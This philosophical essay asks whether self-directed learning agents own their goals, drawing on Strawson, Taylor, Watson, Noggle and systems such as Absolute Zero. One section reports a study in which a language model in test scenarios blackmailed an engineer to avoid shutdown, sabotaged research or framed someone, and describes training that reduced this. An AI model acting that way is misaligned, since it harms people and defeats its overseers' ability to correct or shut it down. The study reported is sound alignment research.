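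They tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. The task set contained 15 tasks they counted as interesting, 90 boring variations such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The system weighted tasks by learning progress, then multiplied the weight of any task the language model labeled boring by 0.001. The agent learned 82 tasks, compared with 55 using learning progress alone and 4 using uniform sampling.

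The same multiplier would have a large effect on the invented arm. If a language model rated stacking as boring, stacking's score would fall from 0.20 to 0.0002, and the arm would fold 91% of the time and push 9%. Deleting stacking from the goal space gave almost exactly the same result, but here the arm can still represent stacking, and its criterion keeps it from stacking.

Later systems relied more on language models. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model compares each newly generated task with the most similar tasks in an archive and judges whether the new one is interesting. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues had a language model write the criterion itself, as short programs that score mathematical concepts. An evolutionary process kept the programs that led to the most discoveries. But only concepts on a list of well-known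 ones that the researchers had drawn up beforehand counted as discoveries, so their list determined which criteria survived.

A language model's judgement of interestingness captures much, but not all, of what mathematicians single out. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested this on Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors mark some theorems as main results. Given only the statements of a marked and an unmarked theorem from the same subfield, the language model rated the marked one higher about 76% of the time. A simple statistical model using features such as proof length did so 78% of the time, and the two combined did so 81% of the time.

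There are reasons for doubt outside mathematics too. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, found that people and models choose substantially different goals. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) argues that we can't assume current language models have a universal notion of interestingness. Even if a model's taste matched people's perfectly, the standard wouldn't be the agent's own, since OMNI's designers decided whose taste to borrow and how much weight to give it.

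The remaining source is a standard stated in words that the agent can cite. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent whose standing instructions encourage it to be curious, explore its environment and understand its files. If asked why it opened a file, such an agent could answer that it was curious about the contents. The invented arm can't answer. An agent can also apply a stated standard to situations nobody foresaw, and someone can argue with the standard.

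But an agent can cite a standard it didn't write, and here the designers wrote the instruction to "be curious". The standard the agent cites may also not be the one that determines its choices. We could test this by replacing "be curious" with "be thorough" and seeing whether the agent opens different files or only explains the same choices in different words.

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) hold in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that an agent with open-ended curiosity must do more than cite a standard; it must itself originate both what to investigate and "what counts as worth understanding". These are separate demands, since an agent could invent every question it investigates but use somebody else's standard for a good question. Their framework also requires a curious agent to act where it expects its predictions to improve, so even an agent that met all their conditions would have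 one standard, better prediction, set by the definition of curiosity.

### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system that shows how far an agent can invent its own goals under someone else's criterion. A single language model acts as proposer, writing small programming tasks, and as solver, attempting them. A task may ask for a program's output, for an input that would produce a given output, or for a program that fits some examples. The system runs the code to check the answers, then trains the model in both roles.

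To score a proposed task, the system has the solver attempt it eight times and computes the average success rate, r. The proposer's reward is

reward = 0 if r = 0 or r = 1, and 1 − r otherwise.

A task therefore earns 0 if the solver never or always solves it, and 0.75 if the solver's success rate is 0.25. The table compares these rewards with 4r(1 − r).

| Successes in eight attempts | r | Absolute Zero's reward | 4r(1 − r) |
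| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives its highest reward to tasks that the solver completes only once in eight attempts, although Zhao and colleagues say that it rewards moderately difficult tasks the most. By contrast, 4r(1 − r) peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Both formulas favour tasks that are neither trivial nor impossible, but they would push a proposer towards quite different tasks.

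Zhao and colleagues describe the tasks as "entirely self-generated by the learner". This is a fair description of the individual tasks, since the system started from a single trivial program and used no human-written problems. But the designers contributed to all three components:

| Component | What the designers supplied | What the model supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal space | The three kinds of task, the code that checks answers, and rules such as a ban on programs with random outputs | The programs it is able to write |
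| Sampling policy | A prompt that shows past tasks and asks for a different one | The proposals, which change as training changes the model |
| Selection criterion | The reward formula | Only the success rates that go into the formula |

The model contributes most to the sampling policy and least to the criterion. The designers also wrote part of the criterion into a prompt. It asks for tasks that are challenging but not impossible, so if the model cited that standard, it would be repeating its instructions.

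The system does well by the weak self-determination claim because nobody tells it which task to write next. Whether this is enough for authorship depends on how much weight the selection criterion deserves.

### The argument for the criterion's priority

The case for placing authorship in the criterion has three premises:

1. When we ask why an agent pursues this goal and not another, the answer cites its selection criterion.
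2. Whatever answers that question governs the agent.
3. An agent governs itself only if what governs it is its own.

It follows that a goal-generating agent governs itself only if its selection criterion is its own. If so, Absolute Zero isn't self-governing, however inventive its tasks are.

Random draws are a problem for Premise 1, because the arm's scores explain its pattern of practice but not why it pushes on a particular occasion. A defender can reply that the question is about the pattern. This seems right, but the argument then applies only to what an agent pursues over time, and it doesn't apply to an agent that samples uniformly.

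The criterion's role is less obvious in Absolute Zero. The solver trains on valid tasks whatever reward they earned the proposer, so the reward formula changes what the model is likely to propose later but doesn't filter the tasks. To explain a particular proposal, we would have to cite the rewards for earlier ones, much as we might explain a child's habit of telling jokes by the laughter that earlier jokes got. The criterion still helps explain the proposal, but less directly than it does for the arm.

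Premise 2 has trouble with options that the goal space leaves out. The goal space explains why the arm isn't tying knots, so by Premise 2 it would govern the arm too. One can reply that limiting an agent is different from governing it. The rules of chess explain why a player didn't move her rook diagonally, but her strategy explains why she moved it to one permitted square and not another. Similarly, the criterion determines which goals the arm favours among those the goal space allows.

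The reply works only if the goal space leaves the criterion something to decide, which it doesn't when stacking is the only goal. So I think Premise 2 is true only of agents with an adequate goal space. The argument can show that owning the criterion is necessary for self-government, but not that it is sufficient.

### Valuing and wanting

Another objection to premise 2 is that explaining behaviour isn't the same as governing it. The craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict explains why he takes the drug, but it would be odd to say that he governs himself by it. We need a way to tell which explanations involve the agent's own standpoint.

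Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, distinguishes what a person values from what she merely wants. In one of his examples, a squash player who is losing badly wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet. He sees no value in doing so, not even a slight value outweighed by other considerations. For Watson, a person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with her beliefs, yields judgements about the best thing to do. Her motivational system is the set of considerations that actually move her. On his account, she acts freely when, and only when, her values move her.

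Watson thinks this improves on Frankfurt's appeal to higher-order desires, because a higher-order desire is still only a desire, and it is unclear why it should have special authority. Values have authority because they are the standpoint from which a person judges what to do. If this is right, Premise 2 should be that an agent is governed by its standards of value, not by whatever explains its behaviour. This fits the priority argument well, since a selection criterion is supposed to be a standard of worth.

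It is harder to say whether the arm's criterion is a value in Watson's sense. The arm has only one ranking of goals, and that ranking moves it. It can't judge a goal worthless and still feel drawn to it, as the squash player does. So we couldn't tell from its behaviour whether learning progress is more like a value or an appetite.

OMNI comes closer because it ranks tasks in two ways that can conflict. Its agent may be improving quickly at collecting seven pieces of wood while the language model classifies the task as boring. The classification nearly always prevails because it divides the task's weight by a thousand. Although this slightly resembles a person resisting a temptation, the classification comes from a separate program, and the designers fixed in advance how much it would count.

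Watson's account also needs to explain why some standards count as values. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that unless he gives reasons for holding these values, he has only moved the regress from desires to values. This objection concerns where a criterion comes from, and it doesn't undermine the distinction between valuing something and being moved by it.

### Can a score be a strong evaluation?

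The philosopher Charles Taylor also distinguishes weak from strong evaluation. He introduced the idea in *Responsibility for Self* (1976). *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* explains that he later revised that paper as *What is Human Agency?* (1985). In weak evaluation, a person weighs options by how much she wants them. She may prefer one pastry to another, though there is nothing wrong with wanting the other. In strong evaluation, she judges the desires themselves as higher or lower, in terms such as courageous and cowardly. She may refuse to abandon a friend because it would be cowardly, even if she badly wants to be safe.

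The two conflicts differ in kind, not just in strength. The pastries compete only because she doesn't have the appetite for both, whereas courage conflicts with cowardice by nature, because part of being courageous is rejecting the cowardly option. Taylor thinks strong evaluators have a depth that "simple weighers" lack, since they can say what is good about one way of living and bad about another.

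The arm's criterion looks like weak evaluation. Stacking scores 0.20 and folding 0.10, so the arm favours stacking, but it would favour folding if folding began to improve faster. The criterion doesn't rule out either goal as unworthy. OMNI's penalty for boring tasks is harsher, but it is still a weight, so a boring task with more than a thousand times the learning progress of an interesting one would score higher.

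Designers could replace the multiplier of 0.001 with zero, so that no amount of progress would make up for being boring. This would reproduce one feature of strong evaluation: some considerations can't be traded off against others. But strong evaluation also needs a contrast between better and worse motives, which a zero multiplier doesn't provide. An email filter, for example, rejects some messages absolutely without judging that sending them is shameful.

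A numerical score can still result from a strong evaluation. A teacher may mark an essay down to 40 because she has considered what honest writing requires and thinks the essay is dishonest. Whether a score is more than weak evaluation therefore depends on how it was reached. OMNI's language model has some of the vocabulary of strong evaluation, since it can describe tasks as trivial or worthwhile, but it uses that vocabulary to judge which skills are worth learning, not whether the agent's reasons for learning them are good. An agent with a standard in words could do better if it rejected a goal because pursuing it would be dishonest, and would otherwise have accepted it.

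Requiring strong evaluation for every goal would be too demanding. A person's choice of pastry is her own, even though it expresses no ideal. Some philosophers doubt that people need to be strong evaluators at all, and *Human agents as strong evaluators* defends Taylor against possible counterexamples from Owen Flanagan and Paul Johnston. Taylor's distinction matters more for the strong self-determination claim, since an agent that examines its standards must be able to find fault with some of them.

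### Standards taken over from other people

According to premise 3, an agent governs itself only if what governs it is its own. One objection is that people often govern themselves by standards they didn't create. An emergency nurse may decide whom to treat first by rules a committee wrote. She still seems to govern her own conduct, especially if she understands the rules and would defend them.

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan give a good account of such cases in self-determination theory, which treats autonomy as a basic psychological need, alongside competence and relatedness. In their sense, a person is autonomous when she feels willing to do what she does and accepts her reasons as her own. This differs from being independent of other people, since she can be autonomous while happily following a friend's advice. If she rejects advice only to prove a point, she may not be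 autonomous.

Deci and Ryan's theory arranges motives by how fully a person has adopted them. A student may study to avoid punishment (external regulation), because she would feel guilty otherwise (introjection), because she thinks the subject matters (identification), or because she thinks it matters and this value fits with the rest of what she cares about (integration). All four are forms of extrinsic motivation, because she is studying for the sake of something else. Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself.

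This is a sensible way to understand "its own" in Premise 3. The nurse's standard is hers because she has adopted it, even though a committee wrote it. This reading also shows why "intrinsic motivation" can mislead when applied to machines. In reinforcement learning, the term often means the agent computes its reward internally. The invented arm does this, but it has never adopted learning progress as a value, because it has no process that could accept or reject it. The same is true of Absolute Zero and its formula.

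Psychologists usually measure these motives by asking people why they do things. A language model's answers would be weak evidence for the same reason its reports of endorsement are. So Deci and Ryan clarify what owning a criterion would involve, but their usual methods don't show whether a particular model owns one.

### Swapping the parts

We can test the priority argument by imagining that two arms, each with the same practice record as the invented arm, exchange parts. The improver has all four goals, scores them by learning progress and draws goals in proportion to their scores. The performer has every goal except folding, scores them by their latest success rate and always picks the goal with the highest score. The table shows what each arm pursues after they exchange one part, starting from the original arms each time.

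| Exchanged part | The improver pursues | The performer pursues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Stack 65%, fold 32%, push 3% | Push 100% |
| Goal space | Stack 95%, push 5% | Push 100% |
| Sampling policy | Stack 100% | Push 64%, stack 33%, throw 3% |
| Selection criterion | Push 53%, stack 28%, fold 17%, throw 3% | Stack 100% |

When the arms exchange goal spaces or samplers, the improver still mostly stacks and the performer still mostly pushes. Only exchanging criteria reverses which task each arm favours. It is then natural to say that each arm is pursuing the other's goals, even though the improver still spreads its practice widely and the performer still doesn't. This supports the priority argument.

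The result depends on the goal spaces overlapping. If the performer could represent only pushing and throwing, giving it the improver's criterion would change nothing, because pushing would still have the higher score. Giving the improver that narrow goal space would make it push every time, as the performer does. In one sense it would then be pursuing the performer's goal, since both arms are trying to get a block to a mark. But the improver would be pushing only because no other available goal offered more improvement, and it would return to stacking once it could represent stacking again. The criterion explains what the arm would do with more options, even when it has little effect on what the arm does now.

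*CompassPlay* (2026) came close to exchanging one selection criterion for another. It used Absolute Zero's set-up for coding tasks and changed only the proposer's reward. The new reward favours tasks that would train the solver in a direction similar to 32 reference problems in mathematics, because the solver can learn more from one task than from another with the same success rate. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics.

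These figures measure what the solver learned, not which goals the proposer chose. *CompassPlay* gives more direct evidence from theorem proving, where the proposer sees a theorem and writes a related one for the solver to prove. With a reward for difficulty, fewer than 1% of eligible proposals were near-copies of the original theorem by the 40th round. With the new reward, which compared each proposal with the original theorem, 96% were near-copies by the 75th round. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. Each method was run once, but the difference in the proposed goals is very large.

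Zhao and colleagues' experiments seem to count against placing authorship in the selection criterion, though they are weak evidence. Their full system averaged 46.8 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. Restricting it to predicting outputs, which narrows the goal space, lowered the average to 43.3. Using a fixed prompt that didn't show past tasks, which changes the sampling policy, lowered it to 43.8. Leaving the proposer untrained, so that the reward formula no longer influenced its proposals, lowered it only to 45.4. The criterion therefore made the least difference to performance, but performance is a poor guide to what the system's goals depended on. A student's exam results can stay much the same while her reasons for choosing what to study change completely. The untrained proposer also still had prompts describing a good task.

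Changing the selection criterion can also break an agent without giving it new goals. *Search Self-play* (2025), in which a model proposes questions for itself to answer by searching, changed the reward for an invalid question from 0 to −0.1. The share of valid questions fell towards zero. The penalty had made the proposer's training unstable, so the fall does not show that the proposer had come to value invalid questions.

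Even a clean exchange of standards between two agents shows only what their goals depend on, not whether each agent's standard is its own. Gangloff found that one set of weights accounts for most of what different groups of mathematicians single out, and that individual authors' tastes are real but small by comparison. If two mathematicians exchanged standards, their choice of problems might therefore hardly change, even if each had a standard of her own before the exchange. Conversely, the dean who gave Ann's values to Beth changed Beth's goals enormously, which is why it matters whether the new values are Beth's own.

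## Who sets the criterion, and whether the question has an end

If an agent governs itself only when its selection criterion is its own, we need to know how a criterion could become its own. The agent could choose one, but to choose for reasons it must already have some way to tell good criteria from bad ones, and that has to come from somewhere too.

Suppose engineers let the invented arm choose between learning progress and novelty. The arm tries each for a thousand attempts and keeps whichever leaves it with the higher average success rate. In a sense the arm has chosen its criterion, but the engineers chose average success as the measure for comparing the two. They could let the arm choose that measure as well, but it would then need another measure to make that choice.

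### Strawson's regress

Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, uses a regress like this to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. He writes about "principles of choice", meaning the preferences, values and ideals by which a person chooses how to be. In terms of standards, the argument runs:

1. When an agent acts for a reason, what it does depends on the standard it applies.
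2. To be answerable for what it does, it must therefore be answerable for that standard.
3. To be answerable for a standard, it must have chosen the standard consciously and for reasons, and the choice must have taken effect.
4. An agent can choose a standard for reasons only if it already has another standard to choose by.
5. To be answerable for the standard it chose, it must be answerable for the one it chose by.
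6. By premise 3, it must have chosen that one too, using a further standard, and so on without end.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is answerable for what they do.

Strawson also gives a plainer version. Heredity and early experience make people what they are at first, and nobody is responsible for either. People can change themselves later, but how they try and how well they succeed depend on what they were already like. Chance may play a part, but nobody is responsible for what happens by chance.

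The conclusion concerns a very strong kind of responsibility, which Strawson explains as the kind that would at least make sense of the idea that eternal torment in hell could be a just punishment. He thinks most people, including many atheists, believe they have it. For example, someone who meets a charity collector outside a shop, just as she is about to spend her last ten pounds on a cake, will feel that what she does next is entirely up to her.

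Authorship of a goal needn't be so absolute. We are asking whether stacking is the arm's goal or its engineers' goal, and the regress rules out both. If the arm isn't the author because its standard came from the engineers, the engineers aren't the authors either, because their standards came from parents, teachers and genes. Anyone who uses the regress to credit the engineers has to explain why it should stop with them.

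### Choosing without a standard

Jean-Paul Sartre accepted that people must be responsible for what they are, and Strawson quotes him on "the choice that each man makes of his personality". On a common reading of Sartre, a person can make this choice without any earlier standard, because the choice itself creates her values. If such a choice, which philosophers call radical choice, is possible, then premise 4 is false and the series could end at a first choice that belonged entirely to the chooser.

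Charles Taylor, who distinguished strong from weak evaluation, objected to this in *What is Human Agency?* using Sartre's own example. A young man in occupied France must either stay with his mother, who depends on him, or leave to fight the Nazis. Sartre held that no moral theory could settle the matter and that the man simply had to choose. Taylor replied that the man faces a dilemma only because both claims already bind him. If his choice made them binding, he could escape the dilemma by deciding that his mother had no claim on him.

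Taylor's objection also applies to a first standard. If the man consults what he wants most, his standard is strength of desire, so the choice isn't radical. If he consults nothing, he may end up going to join the fighting, but he has no reason for going rather than staying. Engineers could reproduce this by having the arm draw its first criterion from a random number generator. Nobody would have picked the criterion for it, but the arm would have no better claim to it than to one the engineers had typed in.

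Robert Kane looks for self-creation in difficult decisions, such as those between duty and desire. He thinks the effort a person makes in such a decision is partly undetermined, and that by making this effort she helps to form her own character. Strawson replies that her existing character shapes the effort and chance supplies the rest, so a person whose efforts turn out well seems merely lucky. Others imagine a self that stands apart from a person's character and decides how to respond to its promptings. Strawson answers that this self, too, would decide as it does because of the way it is.

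### Beginnings that nobody chose

A more promising reply is to deny premise 3 and accept that an agent can own a standard it never chose. Noggle (2005), in *Autonomy and the Paradox of Self-Creation*, develops this reply for people. A small child has desires and habits but not yet a self that could accept or reject them. The self emerges gradually as her concerns become more stable and coherent and she learns to reason and reflect. The concerns at the centre of that first self can be authentic even though she didn't choose them, because there was no earlier self for anyone to impose them on.

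Noggle's account gives a principled reason to stop the regress at a particular point. It also explains why the dean wronged Beth in a way that Ann's parents did not wrong Ann, since Beth already had a self when the brainwashers arrived. But it puts very few limits on how a self is first formed. Parents who bring up a child to despise the neighbours may give her a concern that is authentically hers. Likewise, any standard that designers gave an artificial agent early enough would count as the agent's own if a self later formed around it.

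Gradual revision also denies premise 3, but it relies on what the agent does after the beginning. The agent examines each of its standards using others that it holds fixed for the moment, and it can examine those later. The philosopher Otto Neurath used the image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one plank while standing on the rest.

For example, a young doctor has learned to tell patients the truth, to spare them distress and to defer to senior colleagues. She notices that her seniors hide bad diagnoses, judges this practice by her standard of truthfulness, and stops deferring to them. Years later, she watches a patient beg not to hear a test result, judges truthfulness by her concern about distress, and makes an exception. All of her standards were open to revision, and she never needed one that ranked above the others.

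Strawson can reply that luck still had a large influence. A colleague who started with the same three standards might have met the frightened patient first, relaxed his standard of truthfulness, and then seen nothing wrong with what the seniors did. Neither doctor controlled the order of events. Gradual revision therefore doesn't give anyone the responsibility that would justify eternal punishment. But it gives each doctor reasons for their current standards, and that is a good basis for crediting them with those standards.

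An agent can revise its standards gradually only if they can conflict. The invented arm's only criterion is learning progress, so it could evaluate that criterion only by whether using it leads to learning progress. Having many standards would help little if they all favoured the same conclusions, as they might if a single careful designer had written them.

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a further puzzle from Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already valued. If they don't follow, she has changed but didn't bring about the change herself. Callard answers that values can depend on one another teleologically, so that the value a person is moving towards gives her earlier efforts their point. A man may go to poetry readings because he suspects he is missing something, although he can't yet say what is good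 about the poems. He has a standard to choose by, but he grasps only part of it. Callard's answer denies premise 4 if "already has" means "already fully holds".

Premise 2 also has critics. Compatibilists, who think people can be responsible even if everything they do is determined, require only that a person act free of certain constraints, such as threats, compulsions and hypnotic commands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Berofsky takes autonomy to be a general capacity to respond to reasons, which a person can have whatever the source of her values. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that some of our common-sense ideas about responsibility support a requirement of self-creation, while others contradict it. That weakens Strawson's claim that his argument only draws out what people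 already believe.

| Reply | Premise denied | What the reply puts in its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compatibilism | 2 | Acting without certain constraints is enough |
| Noggle's emerging self | 3 | The first self owns the concerns it formed around |
| Gradual revision | 3 | The agent can examine a standard after acquiring it |
| Radical choice | 4 | The first choice needs no standard |
| Callard's aspiration | 4 | A partly grasped standard can guide the choice |

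Radical choice is the weakest of these replies, because it ends the regress with something that isn't a reasoned choice. The others end it by requiring less than Strawson does. That is reasonable when the question is who deserves credit for a goal, since nobody would deserve credit under Strawson's requirement.

### Learned rewards and the objective outside them

Engineers have built the first steps of the regress. Most reinforcement-learning agents use a reward function that somebody wrote by hand, but an agent's reward can also be the product of learning. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto took evolution as their model. A fitness function F scores an agent's whole history h, while the agent itself learns from a different function, its reward R. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness on average:

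R* = argmax_R E[F(h)]

E is the average over the environments the agent might face and the histories it might have in them while learning from R. A computer search tries many reward functions, lets an agent learn from each, and compares the results.

In one of their experiments, the agent lived in a small grid world with two boxes, and fitness counted only the food it ate. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The search still favoured reward functions that reinforced opening boxes, because an agent that had learned to open them early could eat as soon as food appeared.

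Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues developed a more flexible method in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). Their reward function was a neural network that took in the agent's history. In each simulated lifetime, a new agent learned its policy from that network's rewards alone. An outer step then adjusted the network to increase the total environmental reward, which the researchers had defined, over the whole lifetime. The learned rewards encouraged new agents to explore until they knew which objects were valuable, and then to exploit those objects.

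In both studies, nobody wrote the agents' rewards line by line, but the designers set the objective used to score the learning. Making that objective learnable too would require another objective outside it. Unlike Strawson's series, this one is short, because the engineers eventually specify an objective themselves.

An agent isn't necessarily pursuing the outer objective that shaped its reward. The agent with the boxes opened them while they were empty, which got it no food. Once the search was over, Singh and colleagues could have deleted the fitness function without changing what the agent did. Fitness explains why the agent had that reward function, much as the farm explains why the parents had a child, but the agent wasn't opening boxes as a plan for getting food. A learned reward fails the origin test because an outer objective shaped it, but it can still be a different standard from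 that objective.

In more recent systems, researchers have left more of the work to AI. Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical system in which a language model wrote the criterion, though which criteria survived depended on the researchers' list of known concepts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work out how to train undesirable behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of other models. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, and ran each experiment for about half an hour on one graphics processor. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

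An AI system can thus do most of the work of changing another system's standards, but public benchmarks determined which changes counted as improvements. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the agents can't get a bad method accepted by misleading a human judge.

AI systems have also contributed to the standards themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. Several Claude models are listed as authors. This makes the line between designer and agent less clear, but it doesn't end the regress, since earlier training had shaped whatever standards those models applied to the draft.

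### Can an agent rationally change its final goal?

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and by which it judges everything else. Many writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro, hold that a rational artificial agent would not change its final goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that it might.

An example with invented numbers shows why an agent might not change its final goal. Suppose its only final goal is to photograph bridges. If it keeps this goal, it expects to photograph 900 of them. If it switches to lighthouses, it expects to photograph only the 40 bridges that stand near lighthouses. It can compare these futures only by counting the bridges photographed, so it keeps its goal. If someone offered to photograph 2,000 bridges in return for the switch, it would accept, but only because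 more bridges would be photographed.

This is convincing for an agent that judges everything by the number of bridges, but Totschnig thinks the general claim rests on questionable assumptions about the nature of goals and values. In his view, an AI that develops a general understanding of the world and of itself, as people do, may well modify its final goal in the process. He means that such an AI is possible in principle, not that anyone can build one today.

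This might happen if a goal turns out to depend on a mistake. Imagine a machine from an earlier century whose final goal is to keep the four humours balanced in every patient. It studies physiology and learns that health doesn't depend on four humours, so there is no such balance to keep. It can't go on pursuing the goal as before, and nothing in the goal determines what should replace it. The machine might turn to curing disease, relieving pain or regulating the chemistry of the blood. If it has other standards, it can use them to decide, as the doctor did. Otherwise, it faces something like a radical choice.

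A defender of the usual view can say that the machine's final goal was health all along, and that it only corrected a belief about how to achieve it. That may be the best description of some cases. But if we can always credit an agent with a deeper goal that stayed the same, the claim that rational agents keep their final goals can't be wrong, and we can't use it to predict what any agent will do. The claim is informative only if we identify the final goal before the change.

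Totschnig reserves "full autonomy" for agents that can decide for themselves what their goal will be, which excludes any agent whose goal is predetermined and cannot change. Any change must also come about through reasons the agent can assess. If a faulty memory chip replaced one goal with another, the agent would not have chosen the new goal itself. Assessing such reasons is very difficult for an agent with a single fixed goal, but possible for an agent with several standards, because it can use the others to criticize each one.

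### Teaching with reasons and conditioning

Designers usually install an artificial agent's standards by training, and people acquire many of theirs through teaching. A parent can condition a child not to lie by punishing every lie. The parent can also explain that people stop trusting someone they catch lying, which gives the child a reason to test, apply to new cases and perhaps dispute. A standard learned with its reasons seems more like the child's own, because the child can revise it if the reasons turn out to be bad.

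*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared similar approaches in a language model. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, sometimes behaved badly in fictional scenarios that gave it a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. The researchers measured how often it did so in tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples.

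| Training examples | Rate of misbehaviour |
| --- | --- |
| None added | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations (about 30 million tokens, or pieces of text) | 15% |
| An AI resists similar temptations and reasons about its values (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
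| The same kind of advice, without the final rewriting step | 19% |

Both sets of examples showed the same good behaviour, but one reduced the rate to 15% and the other to about 3%. For the more effective set, the researchers generated the responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. These responses contained more explicit ethical reasoning, so training on reasons along with conduct worked much better than training on conduct alone.

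The advice examples are stronger evidence because they were so unlike the tests. In the examples, a user had the dilemma and the AI only talked about it, whereas in the tests the AI had to act. A person who has learned why coercion is wrong can apply that lesson both when advising on a copyright dispute and when deciding whether to blackmail an engineer. Learning only not to blackmail engineers wouldn't improve their advice. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated check for misbehaviour.

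Giving reasons was not enough, however. In the last step of preparing the advice, a Claude model compared each response with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit more closely. Without that step the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training, although the unrevised responses also gave advice on ethical problems. Evidently it mattered a great deal which reasons the examples gave or how well they expressed them, and the standard for judging them was the company's own constitution.

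In a related experiment, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended values before training them on examples of behaviour. Models given identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. We would expect this if behaviour alone does not determine the standard. A child who sees her father return a lost wallet could conclude that honesty matters or that thieves get caught, and what he has told her beforehand will affect which lesson she draws.

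OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar attempt to shape a model with documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The effects tended to disappear after training in reasoning, and the two kinds of document led to similar scores on more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the models, documents and later training all differed, but they make it hard to say that explanatory documents generally produce lasting standards.

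In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A standard that operates only in situations resembling the training examples is closer to a conditioned habit than to a value, just as a man who is honest at work but lies everywhere else probably doesn't value honesty very much.

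Kutasov and colleagues report two findings that fit Lindsey's assessment. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, a later, much better-behaved model. A new employee can describe her company's values accurately without sharing them, but answers to questions are too indirect to show that a model is doing the same.

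Training also differs from teaching in a deeper way, because a student can reject a teacher's reasons. Kutasov and colleagues gave the model text containing reasons, but the training algorithm made similar text more likely whether or not the model would have accepted those reasons in a discussion. The method was therefore close to conditioning, even though the material resembled teaching. The comparison with Beth applies if the model could already assess its own standards. If it could not, Noggle's account would allow the new standards to form part of its first self, assuming it ever develops one.

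The outcome could still be an agent that responds to reasons, however it came to be one. Researchers could test for this using cases where a standard applies but the reason for it has little force. Suppose a model has learned to avoid deception because deception undermines people's ability to make their own decisions. A user then asks for help with a surprise party for her husband, who has said he would love one. A model that had learned only to avoid deception would refuse, whereas one guided by the reason should help, because the husband has already said he would welcome the surprise. Researchers could also give the model good and bad arguments against the standard, in equally confident language, and check whether only the good ones changed its later behavior. A model that passed these tests could do some of what gradual revision requires, even though its designers had chosen every standard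 it began with.

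## Why the same behaviour can be divided into the three components in several ways

Anyone who argues that one component makes an agent's goals its own assumes that we can tell the components apart. This is easy when engineers write each component as a separate piece of code that we can read. It is much harder when we have only a record of the goals the agent pursued, because agents built quite differently can produce the same record.

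### Three arms with one record

The invented arm scored each goal by the absolute change in its success rate. It drew stacking with probability 0.645, pushing with 0.032, throwing with 0 and folding with 0.323. At least three designs would produce these probabilities.

The narrow arm can't represent throwing because its goal space contains only stacking, pushing and folding. The success rates for these three goals changed by 0.20, 0.01 and 0.10. Its sampler divides each change by their total, 0.31, which gives probabilities of 0.645, 0.032 and 0.323.

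The weighted arm is the original design. It can represent all four goals and uses the same rule, which gives throwing a probability of 0.

The filtering arm also has all four goals, but its sampler proposes each one a quarter of the time, regardless of learning progress. The selection criterion accepts or rejects each proposal, and the sampler proposes again after a rejection. The chance of acceptance is the goal's change divided by the largest change, which is 1 for stacking, 0.05 for pushing, 0 for throwing and 0.5 for folding.

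| Goal | Chance of proposal | Chance of acceptance once proposed | Chance of both | Share of accepted goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stack | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.645 |
| Push | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.032 |
| Throw | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.323 |
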